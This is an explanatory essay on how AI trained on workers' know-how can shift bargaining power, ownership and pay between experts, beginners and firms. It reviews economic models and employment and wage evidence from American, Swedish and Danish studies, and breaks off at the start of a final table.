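The fee a specialist could ask for her knowledge and part of her salary both depend on how well the firm could manage if she refused to share it. Economists who study bargaining start from each side's fallback, which is what that side would have if talks broke down. They then assume that the two sides share whatever they gain by agreeing.

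Suppose the firm earns 100 a year with the specialist and 40 without her, and she would earn nothing if they parted. (Counting only her pay above what she could earn elsewhere is more realistic, but the arithmetic is the same.) Together they gain 60 by reaching an agreement. If they split that gain equally, she gets 30 and the firm keeps 70.

Now the firm trains a language model on her records and could earn 85 without her. Keeping her adds only 15, so she gets half of that, 7.5, and the firm keeps 92.5. Her pay has fallen by three quarters, even though the firm has dismissed nobody, she works as well as before, and the department still earns 100.

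The split need not be equal. The general rule is:

pay = her fallback + γ × (earnings with her − the firm's fallback − her fallback)

γ is her share of the gain, between 0 and 1. Jäger and colleagues' estimates for small German firms suggest a share closer to a quarter than a half. At a quarter, her premium over the market wage falls from 15 to 3.75, still a loss of three quarters. Someone who earns no more than the market wage has no premium to lose. Firms also rarely cut salaries, so the specialist might instead get smaller rises, or her successor might start on less.

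*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) presents a two-period model. What workers reveal in the first period trains an AI system, which the firm can fall back on when it negotiates their pay for the second period. Without the AI, a worker whose know-how adds value θ earns a share γ of it, or γθ. With the AI, the worker earns γ(θ − a), where a is the part of that value the AI can supply. In the paper's example, θ is 60 and a is 45, so the worker's pay falls by three quarters.

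### When the firm's AI still needs her

The figure of 85 assumes that the language model stays as good after she leaves, but suppliers change their letterheads and billing systems. Suppose the 45 that the model adds would shrink by a third each year without her corrections. The firm would then earn 85 in the first year without her, 70 in the second and 60 in the third, a total of 215. With her it would earn 300. If she and the firm negotiate a three-year contract, she gets half of the difference, 42.5, or about 14 a year. That is nearly twice 7.5, but less than half of the original 30.

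*The Capability Transfer* (2026) builds an economic model on this kind of decay. In the model, AI companies keep improving their products at general work regardless of what any one customer does, but the AI improves at firm-specific work only when the firm's own senior staff use it. If they all leave, its ability at that work decays towards zero at the rate at which the firm's tasks change. The specialist's position is therefore strongest where the work changes fastest.

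A firm captures more of an expert's knowledge if it logs her corrections and trains the AI on them. The corrections make her necessary this year, but they also make it easier for the firm to manage without her next year. The firm may also find someone cheaper to make them. A junior clerk could record which held invoices turned out to be wrong, although he would probably miss the ones that only the expert would have held.

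### When she can use a similar one elsewhere

AI can improve her fallback too. Suppose another firm would pay her 10 because a language model would help her be useful there from the first week. The gain from staying is now 100 − 85 − 10 = 5, and she gets 10 plus half of that gain, or 12.5 in total. If the other firm offered 20, she would leave, because her present employer would pay at most 15 to keep her. She would still earn less than the 30 she used to earn.

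This works better for general skill than for firm-specific knowledge, because any employer can subscribe to a commercial language model, but the file about the haulier and the foundry stays with the firm when a worker leaves.

*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) compares a workplace assistant to a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which a man called Otto relies on a notebook as an extension of his memory. Otto owns his notebook, but a workplace assistant usually runs on the employer's systems, under rules the worker may not have set. When she leaves, she loses access to it, while the firm can keep using it. Giving her a copy would not easily fix this, because her judgement is mixed up with client obligations and work the firm paid for.

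### Selling alone or together

Workers who expect this may hold back what they know. Cullen and colleagues tested this with people who earn money by answering online surveys. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, which describes the March 2026 version of the study, half of the 971 participants watched a video explaining that records of their behaviour, including their survey answers, can train AI. Of these, 41% turned down a $10 bonus for sharing their past answers, compared with 25% of those who saw a similar video without that information. The choice involved real money, but survey answers are very different from know-how built up over years in a job, and it is harder to refuse an employer than a stranger.

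In the economic model, holding back is rational for each worker but can be bad for everyone. It reduces output now and makes the AI worse later. In the extreme case where workers lose nothing by holding back, they contribute nothing in the first period, and both they and the firm end up worse off than if the AI did not exist.

About 70% of the workers surveyed in an earlier version of Cullen and colleagues' paper liked the idea of a right to sell their own work data. Such a right could work out badly for them. Suppose two specialists have the same know-how and each adds 60, and an AI trained on the records of just one can supply 45 in either job. If either refuses to sell, the firm can train the AI on the other's records. A single refusal therefore costs the firm nothing, so it has no reason to pay either specialist for her data, and each ends up earning 7.5.

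If they can sell only together, their refusal leaves the firm with no AI. The firm's fallback returns to 40 for each job, and their pay returns to 30 each plus a share of any extra output from the AI. Cullen and colleagues conclude that collective ownership is better for workers than the individual right they prefer, though the model leaves out disagreements within the group. In practice, people's records also overlap less than this, so the specialist could still bargain alone over what only she knows, such as the haulier's habits.

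### Hayek's argument for local decisions

Control is at stake as well as pay. A firm that no longer depends on the specialist's knowledge could have head office, rather than the specialist, decide which invoices to hold.

The classic argument against central planning comes from Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Economists such as Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied that nobody could give the board that information. Much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", which is scattered among many people, hard to put into words and soon out of date. He concluded that where this knowledge can't be passed on, the people who have it should make the decisions that depend on it.

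Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what remains of this argument if AI makes such knowledge transferable. Their economic model has two local managers and a headquarters, for example two cafés and the central office of their franchise. Events unfold in this order:

1. They agree on who will own the cafés.
2. Each of them puts in effort that no contract can specify. A manager might learn what people in her neighbourhood like to eat.
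3. They divide the earnings. Each party's share reflects what it would add to every group that could form, so a party that could do well alone gets more.

Ownership affects how hard people work because they anticipate how the earnings will be divided. A manager who owns her café could run it alone if she fell out with headquarters. Learning local tastes then raises both the joint earnings and what she could earn alone. If headquarters owns the café, she doesn't have that fallback, so she has less reason to learn them.

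Suppose first that local knowledge cannot be transferred. Headquarters can buy both cafés, but each is worthless without its manager's knowledge, so if headquarters reaches a deal with only one manager, it gains nothing from owning the other café. Owning both therefore gives headquarters no extra reason to invest, and it gives the managers less reason to. Total earnings are higher when the managers own the cafés, which is Hayek's conclusion restated in terms of property.

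### When the knowledge can move

If AI can record what each manager knows, headquarters can own that knowledge as well as the café. The best arrangement then depends on two quantities.

The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how many times more a manager's extra effort adds when headquarters directs both cafés together than when it has only hers. If joint direction brings no benefit, λ is 1. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of what her extra effort adds alongside headquarters that she could still achieve alone with her own café. It runs from 0 to 1. Central ownership is more efficient if

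λ > 1 + 3α

The 3 comes from the way the parties divide the earnings. In a manager's share, what she and headquarters could earn together has a weight of 1/6, and what she could earn alone has a weight of 1/2. What all three could earn together has the remaining 1/3, but this amount is the same whoever owns the cafés. Under central ownership, her incentive from the first two terms is λ/6, because she can earn nothing alone. Under local ownership, it is 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying both by six gives the two sides of the condition, λ and 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so if the condition holds, everyone has at least as much reason to invest under central ownership.

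With α = 0.2, the condition requires λ to be above 1.6, meaning that directing the cafés together raises what a manager's effort adds by more than 60%. With α = 0.5, it requires λ to be above 2.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can also be better below the threshold, for instance if headquarters' own effort matters much more than the managers'.

Headquarters must also be able to keep up with all the information. If it can handle only K of N sites, and the sites are alike, the condition becomes

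λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For ten sites and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five of them, but only about 1.24 if it can handle all ten. AI can therefore favour central control both by making knowledge transferable and by letting headquarters process more of it.

Suppose the packaging-machinery firm belongs to a group with ten factories, each with its own accounts specialist. If the same haulier serves most of them, head office could compare the haulier's bills across factories and negotiate one contract, so λ might be high. If each factory has its own foundry and its own old promises, combining the files achieves little, so λ is close to 1 and the knowledge may not be worth centralising even though it can be transferred.

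Central control of this kind is older than language models. In the 1980s, head office at the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, described the manager's job as "to execute the plan – not to plan". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This fits their theory, but retail concentration has many possible causes.

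The condition λ > 1 + 3α identifies the ownership that makes total earnings largest, but doesn't directly predict anyone's wages. A manager who gives up her café loses her fallback, but she may share in larger earnings and could ask for compensation when the parties settle who owns what. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect that centralisation may weaken people's bargaining power, but this doesn't follow from the condition. The accounts specialist never owned the payments system, so she would notice the change mainly in how much she is allowed to decide.

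### Know-how can also flow outwards

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Avi Goldfarb agrees that AI could concentrate control in this way but thinks it could just as well decentralise it. His first reason is that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. In a franchise, the manual often already covers local decisions, while the central office has the experience in marketing and supply chains. If AI makes that experience transferable, a café owner may no longer need the franchise.

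Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow in this direction, but expect central control to keep its advantage where sites gain a lot from coordinating. Goldfarb replies that coordination doesn't require a common owner. Online platforms such as Shopify provide payments, logistics and analysis to millions of small sellers, who still make their own business decisions.

Goldfarb's second reason is that AI gives individuals abilities that used to require a large organisation. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it in an innovation challenge. Both sides refer to Sam Altman's prediction of a billion-dollar company with one employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think it fits a trend towards central control, whereas Goldfarb thinks such a company could equally be an example of one person competing with large corporations.

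The third factor is access to AI. Goldfarb expects powerful AI to spread as quickly as earlier computing did, especially if several companies compete to supply it and regulators permit open models. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 were already using generative AI. He adds that wide access also creates dangers, such as cheaper cyberattacks.

However, wide access to AI does not give workers access to a firm's records. The specialist could set up on her own and check invoices for twenty small companies, using a language model to do most of the reading. This would improve her fallback, but she would start without any of those companies' histories, while the firm would still have its own. Goldfarb's argument is therefore stronger for know-how that is useful in many places than for what a firm has recorded about its own suppliers.

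### Who solves which problems?

These models compare people with their employers. Ide and Talamàs study the whole market for knowledge work and how AI changes the division of labour between beginners and experts.

In their economic model, each person's knowledge is a number between 0 and 1, the fraction of problems that person can solve. A worker takes on one task at a time and produces one unit of output if she solves its problem. If she can't, she may ask a more knowledgeable "solver". Each request takes up a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. A solver can therefore support 1/(h(1 − z)) workers with knowledge z, so a solver can support more workers if they know more. If h is 0.5, one solver can support four workers who can solve half their problems, or ten who can solve 80%.

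Firms can then rent an AI with a fixed level of knowledge. They can run so many copies that some work on their own, and the rent settles at what one of those copies produces. A person who knows exactly as much as the AI can earn no more than that rent, and always earns less than before the AI was available.

The other effects depend on how good the AI is. If it matches ordinary workers, it takes over routine tasks, and some of the people who did them become solvers. The best experts switch to helping AI workers, which leaves less knowledgeable solvers to help the remaining human workers. If the AI matches solvers, it helps the least knowledgeable people directly, and some solvers go back to routine work.

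An AI that can only give advice, by contrast, cannot produce anything alone, so spare copies sit idle and the price of renting one falls to zero. Beginners can then get help without paying an expert.

The table shows what people earn according to Ide and Talamàs's equations if knowledge is spread evenly across the population and h is 0.5. The unit is one solved problem.

| Person's knowledge | No AI | AI at 0.5, can work alone | AI at 0.5, only advises | AI at 0.9, can work alone | AI at 0.9, only advises |
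|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 1.14 | 1.60 | 1.03 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 2.00 | 1.17 |

Suppose the accounts specialist is at 0.9. An AI at 0.5 that works alone raises her earnings by about 40%, because she can oversee several cheap copies that bring her only the hard cases. When the AI reaches her level, she earns less than she did before AI. So an expert who gains from AI today may not keep gaining as it improves. The people at the very top still gain in the table, but Ide and Talamàs find that even these people lose if the AI can solve every problem.

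Beginners earn the most when they have a good AI adviser. In the last column, someone who knows nothing earns 0.90, and the most knowledgeable person earns only 1.17. This resembles the customer-support study, where newcomers' productivity rose most. But total output is always higher when the AI is also allowed to work alone, so a law that limited AI to giving advice would make earnings more equal but reduce output.

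Some of these results follow from generous assumptions. In the model, there is more work than people and AI together can do, so nobody is unemployed. In a variant where computing power is so plentiful that work runs out, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. All firms rent the same AI and compete for staff, so the model leaves out knowledge about one firm's haulier. The model describes the specialist's market wage, whereas the bargaining example describes the premium that her own firm pays on top. An AI that has learned her firm's suppliers but is still poor at unfamiliar problems might reduce her premium while raising what she could earn elsewhere.

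### More than one kind of knowledge

A single scale from 0 to 1 also leaves out differences in what people are good at. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives workers and machines several capabilities. A worker with exactly the AI's capabilities still earns a wage equal to a machine's rent, since hiring her saves the firm one machine. But people who are worse than the AI at one thing can earn more than that if they are better at something else the firm needs. This may hold even when the AI far exceeds them in every field of expertise, provided they are better at coordinating others. As the AI improves, these coordinators move from human teams to AI teams, because good coordination is worth more when the team is more productive.

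The specialist might be in this position if the AI became better than she is at reading invoices but the foundry's owner still confided only in her. The economic model takes as given how long such an advantage would last, so that has to be learned from evidence.

*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) distinguishes codified knowledge, which people get from schooling, from tacit knowledge, which they get from experience. Production needs both. The paper assumes that AI supplies codified knowledge and that neither kind can easily replace the other. More codified knowledge then makes experience relatively scarcer, and the share of output due to experience rises.

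Suppose codified knowledge and experience start out equally important, and a 1% change in their relative price changes the relative amounts that firms use by only 0.5%. If AI doubles the supply of codified knowledge, the share of pay that goes to experience rises from a half to two thirds. On this account, the specialist should gain from AI, while a recent graduate who knows mainly what is in the textbooks should lose.

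This seems to contradict the bargaining example because the two assume the AI has learned different things. A language model that has learned only tax law makes the specialist's experience more valuable, but one that has also learned from ten years of her decisions competes with it. The same firm could well have the first kind this year and the second next year. Pay data can help show which effect is larger now, but not which will be larger once firms have extracted more of their workers' knowledge.

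### Is there a usable rule for replacing someone?

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, offer an exact condition for giving a task to an AI instead of a person. A firm should do so if

AI's cost + λ × AI's risk < person's cost + λ × person's risk

This λ measures how heavily the firm weighs risk, which for AI includes unreliable results, legal trouble and damage to its reputation. It is unrelated to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's λ.

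Suppose the specialist costs €60,000 a year and her mistakes cost an expected €5,000, while an agent would cost €10,000 and its mistakes €30,000. If the firm counts each euro of expected loss as one euro, the agent is cheaper, at €40,000 against €65,000. If the firm weighs losses three times as heavily because one large fraud could ruin it, the specialist is cheaper, at €75,000 against €100,000. The two options are equal when the firm weighs losses twice as heavily.

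This rule is sound accounting, but it is nearly true by definition, because anyone choosing between two ways of doing the same task should take the one that costs less once risk is included. The four numbers are hard to find, especially the cost of mistakes that nobody has noticed yet, and Banerjee and colleagues do not estimate any of them.

The condition also takes the task as given, so a more skilled person just costs more unless the firm counts her skill as lower risk. Banerjee and colleagues therefore find a threshold above which skilled workers cost more than a given AI, though they note that this doesn't make skilled workers more vulnerable in general. Their prediction that middle managers may be the most exposed also rests on an assumption, that both the savings from replacing workers and the obstacles to doing so are greatest at the top of a firm.

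More helpfully, their framework divides the fixed cost of training an AI by the number of places where the firm uses it. If it costs the equivalent of €30,000 a year to build and test a system for deciding which invoices to hold, a group with ten similar departments pays €3,000 for each. A firm with a single accounts department pays the full amount, and no other firm would want to share the cost of learning about its haulier. Firm-specific knowledge can therefore protect a job even when an AI can learn it, because extracting the knowledge isn't worth the expense, though this protection weakens as extraction gets cheaper.

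However, the rule treats the specialist's salary as fixed, and the bargaining example shows why it may not be. With a fallback of 85, the firm earns 15 more by keeping her, so it has no reason to replace her if she will accept less than 15. It should let her go only if its fallback and hers add up to more than 100. A firm that compares the agent's cost with her present salary could dismiss her even though she would have accepted a salary low enough to make keeping her the better choice.

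## What do employment and pay data show?

If many firms had already copied their experienced workers' know-how, labour statistics should show the effects. In jobs where AI can do much of the work, experienced staff like the accounts specialist would lose their jobs or get smaller pay rises than experienced staff in other jobs. Pay might change before employment, since the specialist in the bargaining example lost three quarters of her premium but kept her job. Beginners should do comparatively well, because a firm that has copied her knowledge can give it to a junior clerk.

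So far, employment data show nearly the reverse. Beginners are finding it harder to get hired, while experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs.

### Fewer young recruits

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of firms in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or assist. Its main estimate of exposure uses GPT-4's ratings of individual work tasks.

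Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. In July 2025, the gap was 15%.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment among people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and 4% in the most exposed group, so there was no sign of widespread job losses.

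The gap among young workers comes from hiring. Young people became less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. But after 2022, firms' hiring of young people fell behind in the exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one study, however, that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed college graduates in California.

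A fall in hiring is weak evidence of whose knowledge AI is replacing. A firm that needs fewer people usually stops replacing those who leave before it dismisses anyone, and recruits tend to be young. Suppose a contact centre has 100 staff, 60 of whom leave every year, and a new AI tool lets 88 people do the same work. The centre hires 48 people that year instead of 60, a fall of a fifth, and dismisses nobody. This would happen even if the tool had learned only from the most experienced staff.

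### Measuring tacit knowledge by occupation

To investigate the cause, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on which tasks people bring to Claude, and whether they hand over the whole task (automation) or work on it with Claude (complementary use). Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was 9.8 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation, roughly the typical difference between occupations. The gap shrank steadily with age, and the 0.6-point gap among people over 50 could be due to chance. Complementary use was associated with growth 2.4 points higher among people aged 41 to 49 and 1.5 points higher among those over 50.

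The researchers also compared occupations by the kind of knowledge they require. According to the paper's appendix, GPT-5.4-mini read the titles and descriptions of 7,514 jobs. It scored each job from 1 to 10 for codified knowledge, and separately for tacit knowledge. Its instructions gave examples of each: mathematics, law and programming counted as codified, while negotiation, coaching and repairing machines counted as tacit. The researchers averaged the scores for each occupation and sorted occupations into four groups, according to whether they were above or below average on each score. (The main text describes a different method, based mainly on the education, work experience and training that an occupation requires.)

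Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. After accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation, only the result for tacit knowledge remained statistically clear. The researchers suggest that AI replaces what people learn from textbooks and makes experience more valuable, but stress that this evidence is only suggestive.

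The comparison is weak evidence about AI because it doesn't account for AI exposure. Occupations that need a lot of tacit knowledge may have hired more older workers for reasons unrelated to AI, such as growing demand for their services.

The scores would also leave out most of what the accounts specialist knows. The instructions listed accounting as codified, along with activities such as auditing and checking information, so her job would probably get a high codified score. Her eleven years at the firm would make no difference, because someone who started last week has the same job title. The scores may distinguish a nurse from a payroll clerk reasonably well, but they can't show whether an employer has copied what one person knows about a haulier.

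A different measure gave nearly the opposite result. Valdes-Bobes (2025), in *AI’s Dual Impact on Labor Markets*, measured tacit knowledge by the work experience and on-the-job training that an occupation requires, and took data on AI use from Microsoft's Copilot. Occupations that required more experience scored higher for automation and slightly lower for complementary use. Valdes-Bobes suggests that much modern office experience may consist of routines that a machine can learn. The paper is an unfinished draft and does not cover whether anyone lost pay or work, but it shows how much the conclusion may depend on the way tacit knowledge is measured.

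### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap among young workers, and they give several reasons for caution. One is that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had already risen during the pandemic, by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, which leaves about 17 to explain.

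Exposed occupations also employ many more graduates, and adjusting for education reduces the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 points to 9. It isn't clear which figure is better. If AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. But if graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

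The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 points in the survey, which could be chance, and 13.2 points in the payroll data. The gap in professional, information and financial services was similar in both sources, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. The sources differ most for education, health and public administration.

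Comparisons within the same firm now give less certain results. The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a fall of about 11% for young workers in the most exposed group. The same method now gives a fall of about 5%, which could be due to chance. The estimate for the second most exposed group has changed little, from a fall of about 10% to one of about 12%.

Another public survey, the monthly Current Population Survey, supports the general pattern. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used it and found that young people's employment in highly exposed jobs fell by roughly an eighth relative to other jobs, after subtracting the same comparison for older workers. The number of young people in the exposed jobs hardly changed, and the relative fall came mainly from employment growth in other jobs.

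Critics have proposed other causes, such as higher interest rates. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. In *Looking for the Ladder*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet call the AI explanation "flawed". Brookings, a research institute in Washington, reports that they found job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

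Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect employment generally but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. They added in an August paper that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Accounting for interest rates leaves the 18-point gap almost unchanged. However, their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs.

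The timing of the gap weakens the case that AI caused it, because the models of 2022 could do so little. *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, notes that with additional controls, the payroll study shows no notable decline until 2024. By then models were better and more firms used them, so AI is a more plausible cause of the later part of the gap than the earlier part.

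Remote work is another possible cause of the decline in junior hiring, since beginners learn less when their colleagues are at home. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a study by Lambert and Schindler, based on online professional profiles and job advertisements, in which exposure to remote work explained the decline. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the payroll data, AI exposure explained the decline and remote work didn't, so the result seems to depend on the data used.

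These disputes are mostly about beginners. Even the studies that attribute job losses to AI find no general loss among experienced workers. One of them, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, compares American firms that have adopted AI with those that haven't. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the study found that junior employment fell sharply in the adopting firms, but senior employment hardly changed.

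### Sweden, Finland and Denmark

Swedish data show a similar but smaller pattern. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) used monthly records of everyone employed in Sweden and compared occupations within the same employer. By early 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of people over 50 in those occupations had risen by 1.3%.

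Swedish law gives long-serving staff more protection in layoffs, which may partly explain the older workers' result. The groups' employment had also followed different trends before ChatGPT was released. Lodefalk and colleagues note that other researchers made the same kind of comparison in Finland and found no effect on young workers.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Denmark, because it includes data on who actually used AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants and office clerks, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. By December 2024, using chatbots had raised or lowered average earnings and hours by no more than 2%. The study found no clear effect in any of the 11 occupations or among daily users. Most of these workers negotiate their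 pay every year, so employers had opportunities to adjust it.

Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI also declined in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. If AI were directly replacing young workers, the decline should have been larger where employers encouraged its use. The lack of a difference considerably weakens the AI explanation, although the comparison would miss a change that affected all employers. For example, workplaces that didn't encourage chatbots may also have stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer people soon.

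The Danish study is a weaker test of whether firms can copy know-how, because an employer can buy its staff a chatbot without giving it ten years of their invoices to learn from. The accounts specialist might use the chatbot every day to draft emails to suppliers, and the firm would still depend on her just as much.

### What happened to pay

Pay is a more direct test of the bargaining argument. In the payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay grew at similar rates in more and less exposed occupations, for workers of all ages. Base pay excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs, so this measure could miss some changes.

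Pay after inflation grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs among people who stayed with the same firm, while starting pay rose somewhat faster in exposed jobs among older people who changed employers. The bargaining model would predict this if firms had copied their own staff's firm-specific knowledge while AI made general experience more useful at other firms. But the slower growth was not limited to experienced staff, and all these differences were small, so they are at most weak evidence for that explanation.

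In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (February 2026), Scott Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, looked directly for an effect of experience. He measured tacit knowledge by the experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers in an occupation out-earn entry-level workers. The median premium across 205 American occupations was 40%. It was below 10% for fast-food cooks and dry cleaners, and above 100% for lawyers and credit analysts.

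AI exposure alone had no relationship with wage growth after 2022. Davis then allowed the relationship to vary with the experience premium. The table shows the change in wage growth associated with one standard deviation more AI exposure.

| Experience premium in the occupation | Change in wage growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0% | –0.28 |
| 40% (the median) | –0.05, which could be chance |
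| 90th percentile | +0.2 |

The first two rows imply a straight line:

change in wage growth = –0.28 + 0.00575 × experience premium in %

On this line, AI exposure goes with slower wage growth where the experience premium is below about 49%, and with faster growth where it is higher. Davis concludes that AI replaces both beginners and experienced workers where experience matters little, but complements experienced workers where it matters a lot. The differences are small. On a salary of €60,000, 0.2 percentage points of wage growth is €120 a year.

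### Why the experience premium can mislead

An experience premium reflects more than tacit knowledge. Experienced lawyers earn more partly because they bring in clients and have become partners. In other occupations, pay rises with age under a union agreement, or less able workers leave early and those who remain would have earned more anyway. Tacit knowledge may also add little to pay if many people have it. A good fast-food cook has learned a lot that is hard to put into words, but the restaurant can easily find another. The premium also combines general skill with firm-specific knowledge, and it is measured for a whole occupation, so it can't be used to identify the one accounts specialist who is hard to replace.

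A change in who works in an occupation could also produce part of Davis's result. Suppose beginners earn €30,000 and experienced staff €54,000, a premium of 80%. If firms hire fewer beginners and their share of the workforce falls from 8% to 6.5%, average pay rises from €52,080 to €52,440. That is an increase of 0.7%, or about 0.2 percentage points a year over three years, although nobody has had a pay rise. With no premium, the same change would not affect average pay.

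If Davis's wage figures are averages for each occupation, having fewer beginners could make it look as if AI raised pay where experience is valuable. In computer systems design, for example, average weekly pay rose 16.7% after autumn 2022, compared with 7.5% nationally, while employment fell by 5%. Having fewer beginners doesn't explain why pay grew more slowly in occupations with no pay premium for experience. But the payroll study, which avoids the problem by following people who stayed in their jobs, found no sign that experienced staff in exposed occupations were getting larger raises.

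### Evidence of lower pay

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, does report an effect on pay. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, measuring each one's exposure to AI by how much people actually used Claude for the work. After 2023, growth in inflation-adjusted pay was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on the number of jobs. Edlich and Slok suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages.

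The losses were concentrated among the lowest earners, and top earners had no clear loss, so the results do not clearly fit the bargaining argument, which is about experienced specialists. Only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's summary of a CNBC report, and the economist Ben Zipperer told CNBC that this was too few for a convincing result. Daron Acemoglu of MIT sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly affected pay in any industry or group, though he thinks that in the United States it may eventually reduce pay more than employment.

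The same report cites a comparison relevant to the accounts department. David Autor and Neil Thompson found that the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell by 32% over 40 years, while their pay rose by 39%. The number of inventory clerks grew by 175%, but their pay fell by 13%. Computers changed both jobs. As Davis explains Autor and Thompson's theory, technology raises the value of expertise when it takes over the routine parts of a job, and lowers that value when it takes over the expert parts.

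Estimates of AI exposure usually don't distinguish between automating the routine parts of a job and automating the expert parts. Consider a specialist who checks invoices. If a model matches invoices to delivery notes, she has more time for suspicious ones and may earn more. If it detects the forgeries, a junior clerk can do more of the specialist's job, and the specialist may earn less. Her occupation would count as highly exposed in both cases. Exposure also may not reflect current use. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on how much people use AI.

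### Complement or capture?

The payroll study and Davis suggest that AI complements tacit knowledge. The customer-support study suggests that AI captured some of the best workers' tacit knowledge and gave it to beginners. There are several reasons both could be right.

The most convincing explanation is that the AI had learned different things, as in the economic models. A standard chatbot offers mostly general knowledge, whereas the customer-support tool had also learned from the company's conversations. Those conversations contained nearly everything the workers did, because they worked by typing to customers. The jobs that score high for tacit knowledge in the payroll study involve coaching, negotiating and repairing machines, which leave much poorer records.

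However, this doesn't fully explain what happened in customer service. SIEPR reports that employment of young customer-service workers has fallen since late 2022, while that of older ones has been relatively stable or has grown. If firms were using captured know-how to replace experienced staff with beginners, employment of young workers should have risen relative to that of older ones. High staff turnover may partly explain the fall among young workers, since a contact centre can shrink just by hiring fewer people. Some companies may also let AI answer the simple questions that beginners used to handle, and keep experienced people for the rest.

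Slow adoption could hide the effect of capture, even if that effect were large in some firms. According to the Census Bureau, only about 20% of American firms used AI in mid-2026, and most of those used it for just one or two parts of their business. Presumably far fewer have trained a model on their own staff's decisions. If 5% of firms had done so, and experienced workers there had lost three quarters of a premium that made up 15% of their pay, those workers would be earning about 11% less. Average pay among all experienced workers would have fallen by less than 0.6%, which even the Danish study could not have detected.

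Pay may also adjust late. Firms rarely cut salaries, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say this may be why they found so little change in pay. If an employer reduces the specialist's annual raise by one percentage point, a 10% premium takes about ten years to disappear. In the first year or two, the difference would be hard to tell from an ordinary bad year.

Models have improved a lot since researchers collected most of these data. The Danish records end in 2024 and the payroll data in June 2026. Agents have since become much better at completing whole projects, so the pay data provide little evidence about agents that can work alone. But weak models can't fully explain the results, because the customer-support tool used GPT-3, the weakest model in any of these studies. It seems to have captured know-how because it had good records to learn from.

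### Data that would tell these explanations apart

The explanations predict different results, but to test them researchers would first need to know which firms have trained a model on their staff's work, or turned that work into skill files, and which have only bought a chatbot. The payroll data can't show this because ADP removes the firms' identities. Denmark could find out by adding a question to its survey and linking the answers to its pay records.

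| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
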